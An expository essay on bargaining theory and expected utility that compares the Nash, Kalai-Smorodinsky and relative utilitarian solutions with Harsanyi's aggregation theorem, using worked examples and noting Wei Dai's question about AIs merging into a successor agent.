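# Must a bargained compromise between agents maximize expected utility?

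## The question and the concepts it needs

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will bring about. Bargaining theory deals with two or more such agents who could all gain from an agreement but differ over which agreement to make. If every party to a bargain maximizes expected utility, must their compromise do so too? This question matters most when the parties appoint a successor, a merged agent, to carry out the compromise, because they then have to settle how it will choose.

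Suppose Ana and Ben have inherited a painting. They cannot cut it in two, sell it or take turns with it, and if they fail to agree, it goes to a museum. Each wants to own it and cares about nothing else. Tossing a fair coin seems the natural compromise. Each would rather have the painting outright, but neither has much reason to accept an agreement that gives it to the other.

Suppose they appoint a trustee who maximizes expected utility. The trustee assigns one utility to Ana's getting the painting and another to Ben's getting it, and values the coin toss at the average of the two. An average never exceeds the larger of its two numbers, so the trustee cannot rank the toss above both of its outcomes, as Ana and Ben seem to have wanted. If the trustee thinks it better that Ana have the painting, she gets it. If the utilities are equal, the toss is exactly as good as giving the painting to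 either of them, and the trustee may toss the coin. But any small consideration, such as a slightly drier wall in Ben's house, will break the tie. Ana and Ben were concerned with their equal chances *ex ante*, before the coin lands, but the trustee values the toss only by its possible results *ex post*, when one of them has the painting and the other has nothing.

The bargaining half of the problem goes back to Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, who derived a formula for what two rational bargainers should agree on and noted in passing that a fair bargain might leave it to chance who gains. The other half comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, whose theorem ties a group's utility to a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raised the question about merged agents in 2008 on the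 SL4 mailing list. In July, Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggested that two AIs might do better to merge than to trade. They would build a third AI to optimize a weighted average of their utility functions, check once that it does so, and hand over everything they own. By September, Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, had argued that two AIs that both satisfy standard decision theory may refuse to merge into a third that satisfies it, yet agree to merge into one that does not. He gave one example with opposed goals and another with different prior beliefs, and concluded that a standard of rationality made for individuals may be inadequate for agents that represent groups.

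### Lotteries, utility and independence

A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. The coin toss for the painting is a lottery, and so, as a limiting case, is giving the painting to Ana for certain. An expected-utility maximizer is an agent whose ranking of lotteries follows the probability-weighted average of one utility function. If a lottery gives outcomes x₁, …, xₖ with probabilities p₁, …, pₖ, its expected utility is

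p₁u(x₁) + … + pₖu(xₖ).

The numbers u(x) come from the agent's preferences between lotteries, by a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Amsterdam least, and Bangkok in between. Suppose Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. On a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok would have utility 4, and the traveller's preferences would be the same. The zero and the unit of a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function are therefore arbitrary, and au + b represents the same preferences as u for any positive a and any b.

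Two people's utilities therefore cannot be compared as they stand. Two travellers may both assign Bangkok a utility of 3/4 even though one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. If Ana and Ben both assign the painting a utility of 1, that reflects a choice of units and does not show who wants it more.

A ranking of lotteries fits the formula only if it satisfies four axioms, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) list in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. The ranking must be complete (any two lotteries are comparable) and transitive. It must also meet a continuity condition, which rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no change in the odds could compensate for them. Under the fourth, the independence axiom, mixing the same third lottery, with the same probability, into two lotteries does not change which is preferred. For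 example, someone who prefers tea to coffee must also prefer a lottery with equal chances of tea and water to one with equal chances of coffee and water.

If a group is indifferent between Ana's having the painting and Ben's having it, the independence axiom implies that the group cannot strictly prefer a coin toss between them. Mixing a half chance of Ben's having it into both options turns the first into the coin toss and leaves the second as Ben's having it for certain. By independence, the group must be indifferent between these as well. Nash's assumptions about individuals include the same consequence, that a probability mixture of equally desirable prospects is just as desirable as either. He applied it to each bargainer separately, never to the pair. Harsanyi, who applied such axioms to social preferences, noted that the mixture postulate is the decisive one for obtaining a utility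 function with meaningful intervals, since the others are either needed even for an ordering or nearly trivial.

### Nash's bargaining solution

Ana's utility is u₁ and Ben's is u₂. The feasible set is the set of all pairs (u₁, u₂) of expected utilities that the two can reach together. For the painting, the sure outcomes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and, if the museum gets it, (0, 0). Lotteries over these outcomes fill in the triangle between them. Whenever agents can randomize, the feasible set is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Nash also assumed that the set is bounded and includes its boundary, so that a best point exists.

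The disagreement point d = (d₁, d₂) gives the utilities the agents get if they reach no agreement, here (0, 0). The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible points at which neither agent can gain without the other losing. In the example it is the edge from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which contains the fair coin at (1/2, 1/2), every biased coin, and both outright gifts. All of these are efficient, so efficiency alone does not select the fair coin.

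Nash asked which single point two equally skilled bargainers should expect to reach in any problem where both can gain. He imposed four conditions, which *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (Volij and Winter, 2002) states as follows.

- Pareto optimality: no feasible agreement is better for both agents than the selected one.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both agents get the same utility.
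- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some feasible agreements drop out and the selected one is still available, it remains selected.
- Invariance: a change in the zero or unit of either agent's utility leaves the underlying agreement as it was.

The condition about irrelevant alternatives is easy to confuse with the independence axiom, but it concerns shrinking the menu, whereas the axiom concerns mixing lotteries.

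Only one rule meets all four conditions. It selects the feasible point that maximizes

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

the product of the agents' gains, among the points that leave neither below the disagreement point. Nash's proof is short. Put the disagreement point at zero and choose units so that the point with the largest product is (1, 1). Then no feasible point has u₁ + u₂ greater than 2. If there were one, convexity would put the whole line from it to (1, 1) inside the feasible set, and some point on that line would have a product above 1. So the feasible set lies on one side of the line u₁ + u₂ = 2, and a large enough square with one side on that line, symmetric between the agents, encloses it. For the square, symmetry and Pareto optimality leave only (1, 1). The original feasible set is smaller and still contains (1, 1), so by independence of irrelevant alternatives (1, 1) is the solution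 there too.

For the painting, a coin that gives it to Ana with probability p has the product p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, and it is zero if either person gets the painting for certain. Multiplying Ana's utility by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the maximum stays at p = 1/2. The two people's attitudes to risk don't matter either. In *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, de Clippel (2009) notes that when the only outcomes are one side's prize, the other side's prize, or neither, the only possible attitude to the lotteries is to prefer a higher probability of one's own prize.

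The coin toss can arise even when the good is divisible. Volij and Winter describe two risk-loving agents who bargain over a dollar that they could split. The Nash solution gives each agent the whole dollar with probability 1/2. For two risk-averse agents, it gives a definite division instead.

De Clippel questions the authority of the four conditions because Nash states them in terms of utilities. He constructs five problems, four about money and one about apples and bananas, whose feasible sets are identical when plotted in utilities. Only in the first are the bargainers plainly in the same position. Nash's symmetry condition applies to all five, so it covers more cases than its motivation, equal bargaining ability, supports. De Clippel does recover the Nash solution from conditions on goods and lotteries, but he has to add the condition that preferences about unavailable agreements must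 not affect the result. That seems a modest addition, and it leaves the coin toss in place.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Harsanyi began from the group's preferences rather than from bargaining. Suppose that each member's ranking of lotteries satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, that the group's ranking satisfies them too, and that the group respects unanimity: it is indifferent when every member is, and it prefers one lottery to another when some member does and none objects. Then, as Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the theorem, there are positive weights such that the group's expected utility is the weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, plus a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. For two agents the form is

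w₁u₁ + w₂u₂.

The theorem does not imply that the weights are equal, and the weights have meaning only relative to the scales used to measure u₁ and u₂. If we double the numbers on Ana's scale and halve her weight, the group's ranking does not change. The theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes.

On the scales above, every point on the painting's frontier has the same total, 1, under equal weights, so the trustee is again indifferent. Under unequal weights, the total is highest when whoever has the larger weight gets the painting.

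### Three senses of the question

The question "Must a compromise maximize expected utility?" can mean at least three things, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

- The single-point sense: does the agreed point maximize some weighted sum in the problem at hand?
- The ranking sense: can the compromise's ranking of all lotteries be that of an expected-utility maximizer, given that it may put a coin toss strictly above both outcomes?
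- The fixed-weights sense: do the same weights govern the compromise's choices across different problems and at different times?

One of Nash's examples shows how easily a bargain can satisfy the single-point sense. Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. On Nash's table of utilities, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, and no other bargain gives a larger product of gains. The bargain does not maximize the unweighted sum, because Bill gives up the ball, which he values at 2 and Jack values at only 1. But it does maximize the sum that weights Bill's utility by 5 and Jack's by 12, because each good then adds most to the sum where the Nash solution puts it. Someone who saw only this bargain could not tell whether it was chosen to maximize the product or that weighted sum.

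The ranking sense requires more, because a ranking covers options that nobody chooses. The form of the product formula doesn't settle whether its ranking fits expected utility, since different formulas can rank lotteries identically. The cube of a weighted sum, for example, ranks all lotteries just as the sum does. Mongin and Pivato make the general point that any increasing transformation of a utility function represents the same preferences, although most such transformations lose the expected-utility form. A merged agent that tosses the coin might only be breaking a tie, so a better test is whether it would give something up for the toss. Suppose that the only toss on offer carries a 2 per cent risk of losing the painting to the museum, so that Ana and Ben have a 49 per cent chance each. The product is then about 0.24, compared with zero if the painting is simply given to one of them.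 Any maximizer of a weighted sum with positive weights would rather give the painting to Ana or to Ben than run that risk.

In the fixed-weights sense, the difficulty appears even without a preference for randomizing. Volij and Winter imagine two agents who divide 50 poker chips and whose preferences are linear in money. At first every chip pays its owner one cent. Then the second agent's rate rises to two cents a chip. The invariance condition requires the division of the chips to stay the same, even though the actual stakes have changed and not just the scale used to measure them. If we maximize an equally weighted sum of the money each agent receives, an even split is among the best divisions in the first problem, but in the second every chip should go to the second agent. To make the even split optimal in the second problem, the first agent's weight must be twice the second's, but those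 weights would give the first agent all 50 chips in the first problem. So although each even split maximizes some weighted sum, no single pair of weights makes both optimal.

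## Why the Nash solution is not an expected-utility ranking of lotteries

Nash used the product of gains to pick one point from a feasible set, but the product also ranks all the lotteries that leave neither agent below the disagreement point. Suppose the disagreement point is (0, 0), outcome a gives Ana a utility of 4 and Ben a utility of 1, and outcome b gives Ana 1 and Ben 4. Both products are 4, so a and b rank equally. If Ana and Ben toss a fair coin between a and b, each has an expected utility of 2.5, and the product is 6.25.

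The independence axiom doesn't allow this. As with the painting, mixing a half chance of b into both outcomes turns a into the coin toss and leaves b as it is. The two should still be tied, but they now score 6.25 and 4. The violation also occurs without an exact tie. Suppose b gives Ben 4.2 instead of 4, so that b beats a by 4.2 to 4. After the same mixing, a becomes a coin toss with expected utilities of 2.5 and 2.6. The coin toss scores 6.5 and b still scores 4.2, so the order reverses.

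The reason is the order of the arithmetic. The formula first averages each agent's utility over the whole lottery and only then multiplies. For a lottery that gives a with probability p and b otherwise, the product works out as

p·a₁a₂ + (1 − p)·b₁b₂ − p(1 − p)(a₁ − b₁)(a₂ − b₂).

The first two terms are the probability-weighted average of the two outcomes' products. The last term raises the lottery's product above that average whenever the agents disagree about which outcome is better, because the two differences then have opposite signs. In the example it adds 1/4 × 3 × 3 = 2.25, which is the gap between 4 and 6.25.

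Taking the square root or logarithm of the product doesn't change the ranking, so the coin toss still ranks above both of its outcomes. On a graph of the two utilities, the points with a product of 4 form a curve that runs through (4, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 4) and bends towards the origin, so the straight line from a to b passes above it. An expected-utility ranking that depends only on the two agents' utilities has straight, parallel indifference curves.

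The trustee could instead assign each outcome the product of the two agents' utilities and maximize the expected value of that product. This rule would satisfy the independence axiom, but it can overrule a preference that both agents share. Under it, the coin toss scores 4, like a and b. An outcome that gives each agent 2.2 for certain scores 4.84, so the trustee would choose it over the toss, even though Ana and Ben each expect 2.5 from the toss and both prefer it.

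### Two conditions called independence

Nash assumed the independence axiom only for each person's own preferences. For the bargain itself, he assumed independence of irrelevant alternatives and argued for it separately. Suppose two people would settle on a certain point when a large set of bargains is open to them. Then they should also be willing to promise not to pursue any bargain outside a smaller set that contains the point, since this promise restricts them less than settling on the point itself. The promise leaves them with the smaller problem, which should therefore have the same solution.

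This argument concerns consistency between menus, which is closely tied to having a single ranking. Peters and Wakker (1991), in *Independence of irrelevant alternatives and revealed group preferences*, showed that a continuous and Pareto-optimal solution for two agents maximizes some function of their utilities if and only if it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. (With three or more agents, they needed a stronger condition, the strong axiom of revealed preference.) The function's indifference lines can be straight, as for u₁ + u₂, or curved, as for u₁u₂. Maximizing either function satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, provided that some rule settles ties consistently.

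The curvature comes from invariance, the condition that the choice of units must not matter. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, give a short derivation, in a setting where a solution may select several points at once. They begin with a solution that is efficient, continuous and consistent between menus, and hence maximizes one complete and transitive ranking of utility pairs. Invariance then implies that we can multiply Ana's utility by the same positive number in both of the pairs we are comparing without changing which ranks higher. In logarithms, this multiplication becomes an addition. So the ranking of pairs of logarithms stays the same when we add the same amounts to both, and by a theorem of de Finetti's such a ranking must follow a weighted sum,

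w₁ log u₁ + w₂ log u₂.

This expression is the logarithm of a weighted Nash product, and with equal weights it ranks utility pairs exactly as Nash's formula does. It has the additive form that Harsanyi derived for groups, but it adds the logarithms of the agents' utilities, while a lottery averages the utilities themselves. The ranking is therefore incompatible with expected utility unless one agent has all the weight. Nash's conditions on menus and on units each look harmless, but together they exclude any expected-utility ranking that gives weight to both agents.

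Economists have also criticized the condition on menus because removing options can weaken one side's position, and the condition prevents the bargain from responding. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, used a different set of four axioms and reached a different unique solution. The economist Rachmilevitch notes that, among solutions that are weakly Pareto optimal, symmetric and unaffected by the choice of scale, only Nash's satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, and only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies a monotonicity condition. Roughly, monotonicity means that an agent does not lose when the set of options expands in that agent's favour.

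The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution makes the smaller of u₁/m₁ and u₂/m₂ as large as possible, where m₁ and m₂ are the highest utilities Ana and Ben could each reach, measured from the disagreement point. When the agents can randomize, both get the same fraction of their highest utility. Used as a ranking, this rule violates the independence axiom, as the product does. If 4 is the most either agent can get, then a and b each leave one agent with a quarter of the maximum, while the coin toss gives both five eighths.

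Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, weakens Nash's condition by requiring consistency only between problems in which all agents have the same maximum utility. Together with standard axioms, this weaker condition leads to a family of solutions built from weighted products of scaled utilities, with Nash's solution at one extreme and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution at the other.

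Nakada and Nakamura object to another consequence of the condition. Suppose a group cannot decide between an equal outcome and an unequal one with a higher total, so it accepts both. Then a new outcome becomes available that is better for everyone than the equal one but has a lower total than the unequal one. The sensible reaction is to accept the new outcome and the unequal one and drop the old equal one. The set-valued form of Nash's condition forbids this, because the old outcome must remain selected if the unequal one does. Nakada and Nakamura's weaker axioms allow it, and the solutions that satisfy them always select at least the points that some weighted Nash solution selects, and often more. They want to allow for indecision and do not address the coin toss. Nakamura's restriction to equal maxima is more relevant here, because a closely related restriction had already turned out to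 be compatible with a linear ranking.

### Relative utilitarianism

Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, takes the conflict over an indivisible item as the starting point and looks for a bargaining solution without it. Peitler calls a solution rational if the points it selects are the most preferred ones under some von Neumann-Morgenstern preference relation. The solution may select several points, which are then tied for best. Two axioms express what rationality implies about randomizing:

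- No benefit of randomization: if the solution selects a point when the agents cannot randomize, it still selects that point when they can.
- Convexity: if the agents can randomize and the solution selects two points, it also selects every mixture of them.

The first axiom reflects the fact that an expected-utility maximizer never does strictly better by mixing two options than by choosing the better one. The second, convexity, reflects the fact that mixing two equally good options never leaves the maximizer strictly worse off. Nash's solution trivially satisfies convexity because it selects only one point when the agents can randomize. The first axiom rules nothing out when all feasible sets are convex. Peitler therefore had to test the solutions on problems without lotteries, using extensions of the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky formulas that other economists had proposed.

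The test case is an L-shaped feasible set. Suppose that Ana and Ben have no way to randomize, and that whoever misses out on the painting gets a good copy, which both now value at a fifth of the original. The utilities are (1, 0.2) if Ana gets the original and (0.2, 1) if Ben does. If either can also throw away some of the benefit, the feasible set consists of every pair of utilities between 0 and 1 in which at least one agent gets no more than 0.2.

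The extended Nash solution selects the two tips of the L, (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1), each with a product of 0.2. If Ana and Ben can toss coins, the feasible set expands to include everything between the tips, and the Nash solution moves to (0.6, 0.6), where the product is 0.36. It drops both earlier points, so randomizing brings a strict benefit. The extended Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has the same problem. It selects the inner corner, (0.2, 0.2), in the L and moves to (0.6, 0.6) with lotteries. Peitler's proof works the same way for a copy of any value strictly between 0 and 1.

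The axiom assumes that permission to randomize does not change the group's preferences, which goes beyond the definition of a rational solution. Peitler explicitly does not insist that one preference relation should apply to every feasible set, so without the axiom, a defender of Nash could reply that the arbitrator has one preference for the L and another for the filled-out set. The assumption seems reasonable, since lotteries add no new outcomes and do not raise the best that either agent can hope for.

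Peitler's theorem adds four more conventional conditions. Pareto optimality and invariance are much as before. Symmetry has to be weaker, because without lotteries the old version can conflict with efficiency. If the only options are (0, 0), (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), a rule that insists on equal utilities must choose (0, 0). The weak version says only that if a symmetric problem has (1, 0.9) in its solution, it has (0.9, 1) there too. Independence of irrelevant alternatives also becomes weaker: it applies only when the removal of options leaves m₁ and m₂ unchanged. One solution alone satisfies all six conditions. It is called relative utilitarianism, and it selects the feasible points that maximize

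u₁/m₁ + u₂/m₂.

Each agent's utility runs from 0 at the disagreement point to 1 at that agent's best outcome, and the solution maximizes the sum.

The proof for two agents resembles Nash's. It starts with a symmetric problem without lotteries in which the only efficient points are (1, x) and (x, 1). Weak symmetry and Pareto optimality select both. When lotteries are allowed, the "no benefit of randomization" condition keeps both points in the solution, convexity adds the line between them, and Pareto optimality excludes everything below that line. The solution is therefore the whole edge on which u₁ + u₂ = 1 + x. For any problem in which both maxima equal 1, x can be chosen so that this edge just touches the feasible set. The feasible set then lies inside the symmetric one and has the same maxima, so by the weak condition on irrelevant alternatives, the solution consists of the points where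 it touches the edge, which are the points with the largest sum. Invariance extends the result to all other utility scales. Nash's symmetry condition would instead select only the midpoint of the edge in the symmetric problem.

Peitler shows that none of the six conditions is redundant by finding, for each, a solution that violates only that one. The Nash solution violates only the axiom of no benefit of randomization, so that axiom alone distinguishes it from the solution that satisfies all six.

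Together, the two axioms about randomizing are still weaker than the independence axiom. A solution whose indifference lines are straight but fan out instead of running parallel violates independence, yet it satisfies both axioms, along with Pareto optimality, invariance and the weak condition on menus. In the theorem, weak symmetry rules out such solutions. When Peitler drops symmetry to allow for unequal bargaining power, the theorem needs a continuity condition and a direct counterpart of the independence axiom instead. The result is a version of relative utilitarianism in which each agent's scaled utility has a fixed weight.

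In the painting example without the copy, relative utilitarianism is the same as the equally weighted sum, so it permits giving the painting outright to either agent or tossing a coin for it. Anyone who values the toss for its fairness will find this too permissive, though Peitler would allow the coin toss to break the tie.

Peitler describes a game in which agents who know each other's utility functions would reach such a solution without an arbitrator. Each agent proposes an outcome and a probability for each agent. If the proposals match, they carry out the outcome at once. If not, the proposal with the higher total of probabilities goes to a vote, starting with the agent who made the other proposal. If an agent votes no, there is a lottery. With the probability that the proposal assigned to that agent, the agent chooses any outcome, and otherwise there is no agreement. On the scale from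 0 to 1, a no vote is therefore worth that probability. An agent accepts an outcome worth more than this and rejects one whose value to that agent the proposal overstates. Under some technical assumptions about the available outcomes, every equilibrium maximizes the sum of scaled utilities. The equilibria exclude outcomes in which one agent gains nothing, such as an outright gift of the painting.

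### What the scaling costs

An example shows what has happened to the condition on menus. Ana and Ben also inherit a house and have three plans for it. If they don't agree, they get (0, 0). Turning the house into Ana's studio gives (20, 9), renting it out gives (16, 12), and turning it into Ben's workshop gives (0, 20). They can also draw lots between plans.

Each agent's highest utility is 20. Relative utilitarianism divides each agent's utilities by that agent's highest and adds the results. The studio gets 20/20 + 9/20 = 1.45, renting gets 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, and the workshop gets 1, so it selects the studio. If the town then forbids workshops, Ben's highest utility drops from 20 to 12, and his utilities count for more on the new scale. The studio now gets 1 + 9/12 = 1.75 and renting gets 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. Ana and Ben therefore rent the house out, although neither agent's utility for the studio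 or for renting has changed.

| Solution | All three plans available | Workshop forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Rent it out | Rent it out |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 5/6 rent it out, 1/6 workshop | 5/9 rent it out, 4/9 studio |
| Relative utilitarianism | Studio | Rent it out |

The Nash solution stays the same when the workshop is removed, as its condition on irrelevant alternatives requires. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, removing the workshop lowers Ben's expected utility from about 13.3 to about 10.7. Under relative utilitarianism, removing it raises his expected utility from 9 to 12. Ben would therefore benefit from having his favourite plan forbidden before the bargaining starts, which is hard to defend as an account of bargaining power.

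Peitler's justification is that different people's utilities have no common unit, and the best outcome each agent could hope for supplies one. When that outcome changes, the unit changes, and the group may evaluate the remaining options differently. This convention is coherent, but the agents' preferences do not require it. Ana and Ben still rank the studio, the rental and every lottery between them exactly as they did before the town's decision.

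Peitler notes that a solution cannot combine the linear ranking and freedom from units with full independence of irrelevant alternatives. The original painting example shows why. By the steps of the proof above, the solution must include every efficient point from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Now suppose that Ben could also have received a drawing, but only together with the painting, and that the drawing would have doubled his utility. The efficient points would then have run from (1, 0) to (0, 2). This is the same problem with Ben's numbers doubled, so by invariance the solution would have included all of these points. If the drawing is lost, (1, 0) is the only one of them that remains feasible. Full independence of irrelevant alternatives would therefore give Ana the painting for certain, but symmetry requires the solution to treat Ana and Ben alike.

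Relative utilitarianism thus maximizes expected utility in the ranking sense within each problem, because fixing the options also fixes m₁ and m₂, and the group then ranks all lotteries over those options by a single weighted sum. It does not maximize expected utility in the fixed-weights sense, because the weights can change with the options. In the house example, the weights are 1/20 each at first, and 1/20 and 1/12 after the workshop is gone. No single pair of weights puts the studio above renting in one case and below it in the other. Someone building a merged agent on this principle could not write down its utility function until the list of options was final, and would have to rewrite it whenever a change in the options moved either agent's best outcome relative to the disagreement point.

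Peitler also proves that if we give up invariance instead, but require full independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axioms about randomizing, Pareto optimality and weak symmetry, the only solution is to maximize the plain sum u₁ + u₂. The sum uses the same weights in every problem, but it makes sense only if the units of utility are meaningful. Suppose utility stands for willingness to pay, and one person would pay $100 for an item that the other values at $50. Maximizing the sum gives the item to the person who would pay $100. Under invariance, this case is no different from one in which both would pay $50. To use a plain sum, Ana and Ben would first have to agree on an exchange rate between their utilities.

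## Harsanyi's theorem and whether a group must obey the independence axiom

Relative utilitarianism and the plain sum are both weighted sums of the members' utilities, and Harsanyi's theorem explains why this form is so common. If a group maximizes expected utility and respects its members' unanimous preferences between lotteries, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. The proof for two agents takes only a few lines, and it shows how much the result depends on the premise that the group maximizes expected utility, which is the point in dispute.

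### The theorem and its proof

Let U₁(p) and U₂(p) be the expected utilities that Ana and Ben get from a lottery p, and let V(p) be the group's expected utility from it. The proof needs only a weak unanimity condition called Pareto indifference: if Ana and Ben are each indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

Two lotteries with the same expected utility for Ana and the same expected utility for Ben therefore have the same value for the group. The group's value depends only on these two expected utilities, so we can write V(p) = F(U₁(p), U₂(p)) for some function F on the feasible set.

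Now mix two lotteries, taking p with probability t and q otherwise. Ana's expected utility from the mixture is t times her utility from p plus 1 − t times her utility from q, and the same goes for Ben. Because the group maximizes expected utility too, V averages in the same way. So for any two feasible points x and y,

F(tx + (1 − t)y) = tF(x) + (1 − t)F(y).

Only a weighted sum, plus a constant, satisfies this equation everywhere. In the painting example, set the group's utility at zero if the museum gets the painting, and let w₁ = F(1, 0) and w₂ = F(0, 1). Any point (u₁, u₂) in the triangle is a lottery that gives the painting to Ana with probability u₁, to Ben with probability u₂ and to the museum otherwise. Its value is therefore

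F(u₁, u₂) = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂.

If the feasible set extends beyond the triangle, we can mix any point outside the triangle with a point in its interior, choosing odds that put the mixture inside the triangle. We know F at the mixture and at the interior point, so the averaging equation determines F at the outside point, where it again equals the weighted sum.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use an example about fruit to show where the addition comes from. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one lottery, a fair coin decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In another, the coin decides which of them gets the fruit they like, and the other gets a coconut. Each person has a one-half chance of getting the fruit they like in either lottery, so both people are indifferent, and the group must be indifferent too. If the group assigns a value of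 zero to both getting coconuts, the first lottery is worth half the value of pleasing both people. The second is worth half the value of pleasing Ann alone plus half the value of pleasing Bob alone. The value of pleasing both must therefore equal the sum of the values of pleasing each alone.

Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, gives a short linear algebra proof for any number of agents. The proof treats each utility function as a list of numbers, one for each outcome. If the group's list were not a weighted sum of the members' lists plus a constant, a small shift of probability between outcomes could change the group's expected utility without changing any member's. Pareto indifference rules this out.

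### What the theorem leaves open

Pareto indifference alone does not make the weights positive. A group that maximizes −u₁ − u₂ is indifferent whenever both its members are, but it prefers the worse lottery whenever they agree on which is better. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, lists what each stronger condition adds. If the group finds a lottery at least as good whenever every member does, no weight is negative. If it also strictly prefers a lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody, every weight is positive.

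The weights are unique, up to a common factor, if for each member there are two lotteries that differ in value for that member alone. The museum makes this possible in the painting example. For example, Ben does not care whether Ana or the museum gets the painting, but Ana does. Without the museum, every lottery would satisfy u₁ + u₂ = 1, so adding 5 to both weights would raise the group's utility by 5 for every lottery and would not change any choice.

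The theorem gives no reason to choose one set of positive weights over another. Amartya Sen also objected that the weights might depend on the utility functions being combined. Harsanyi's theorem considers a group whose members have fixed preferences, so it allows the weights to change when Ben's preferences do. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, answers this objection by considering a rule that produces a group ranking for every possible combination of utility functions. He assumes that each ranking satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and Pareto indifference, and that the group's ranking of two lotteries depends only on the members' utilities from those two. Under these assumptions, the same weights apply to every combination of utility functions, except for some very small sets of lotteries.

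Mongin's last assumption is strong here. If the choice of units must not matter either, multiplying Ana's utilities by ten must leave the group's ranking unchanged. With fixed weights, this is impossible unless one of the two agents has zero weight. Relative utilitarianism avoids this problem because its weights depend on each agent's best outcome, and therefore on utilities outside the pair of lotteries the group is comparing. Harsanyi's premises do not provide the exchange rate between the agents' utilities that fixed weights require.

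Sen also objected to the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism. Harsanyi considered it a strong one (Pivato and Tchouante 2024), but Sen and others disagreed for what Mongin and Pivato describe as technical reasons connected with von Neumann-Morgenstern theory. Classical utilitarianism adds up welfare, while von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities only represent preferences between lotteries. If someone's welfare were the square of their von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, the sum of the utilities would not be the sum of the welfare. This is a serious objection to Harsanyi's moral conclusion, but it does not help Ana and Ben avoid a weighted sum, because they want a trustee to act on their preferences between lotteries, however those preferences relate to welfare.

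### Groups that give up independence

Mongin quotes Harsanyi's later remark that the theorem rests on "almost trivial" philosophical assumptions, namely Pareto optimality and Bayesian rationality. Anyone who thinks a group may strictly prefer a coin toss to either of its outcomes will disagree that the second assumption is almost trivial.

Suppose we keep the Pareto conditions for lotteries but no longer require the group to satisfy the independence axiom. The first half of the proof still works, so the group's value is some function F of the two expected utilities. The averaging equation no longer has to hold, so F can have any shape as long as it increases when either agent's expected utility does. The Nash product meets this condition wherever both agents gain something. It is less satisfactory when either gains nothing, because it gives a score of zero both to Ana having the painting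 and to the museum having it, although Ana prefers to have it herself and Ben is indifferent.

In *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, Epstein and Segal (1992) ask what can replace independence if we want a group to value fair chances. They keep the strong Pareto condition and continuity, and add two other conditions.

- Mixture symmetry: if the group is indifferent between a and b, then a one-third chance of a with a two-thirds chance of b is as good as the reverse, and likewise for any other odds.
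- Randomization preference: if the group is indifferent between a and b, but one member prefers a and another prefers b, then the group strictly prefers a fair coin toss between them.

If a group is indifferent between a and b, independence makes every mixture of the two as good as either, so independence implies mixture symmetry. Epstein and Segal defend the weaker condition on the grounds that such a group has judged that its members' competing claims balance. Preferring a two-thirds chance of a and a one-third chance of b to the reverse would show a bias that contradicts this judgement.

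They prove that F must then be quadratic, a polynomial of degree two, with indifference curves that bend towards the origin like those of the Nash product. One family of such functions treats two agents alike:

λ(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂, with λ at least 0 and less than 1.

At λ = 0 this is twice the Nash product. As λ approaches 1, it approaches (u₁ + u₂)², which ranks lotteries as the sum does. With two agents, Nash's formula and Harsanyi's are therefore the two ends of a single scale. The closer λ is to 0, the more the group penalizes a gap between the agents' expected utilities. The utilities must have a common unit and a common zero, except that at λ = 0 a change of unit makes no difference.

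With three agents, the Nash product no longer fits the theorem. The utilities (1, 1, 8) and (2, 2, 2) both have a product of 8. A lottery between them with a one-third chance of the unequal outcome has a product of about 11.1, but one with a two-thirds chance of it has a product of about 10.7, which violates mixture symmetry. Epstein and Segal show that a preference for fair chances can be orderly without satisfying independence, but their conditions do not single out the Nash product, and they exclude it for larger groups.

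### Groups that give up unanimity about lotteries

A group can instead keep expected utility and give up the Pareto conditions for lotteries. It could then care about equality in the final outcomes. In the fruit example, one lottery pleases either both people or neither, so it always ends in equality. The second always leaves one person better off. An egalitarian may prefer the first lottery, but Ann and Bob are both indifferent between the two, so Harsanyi's premises rule out that preference.

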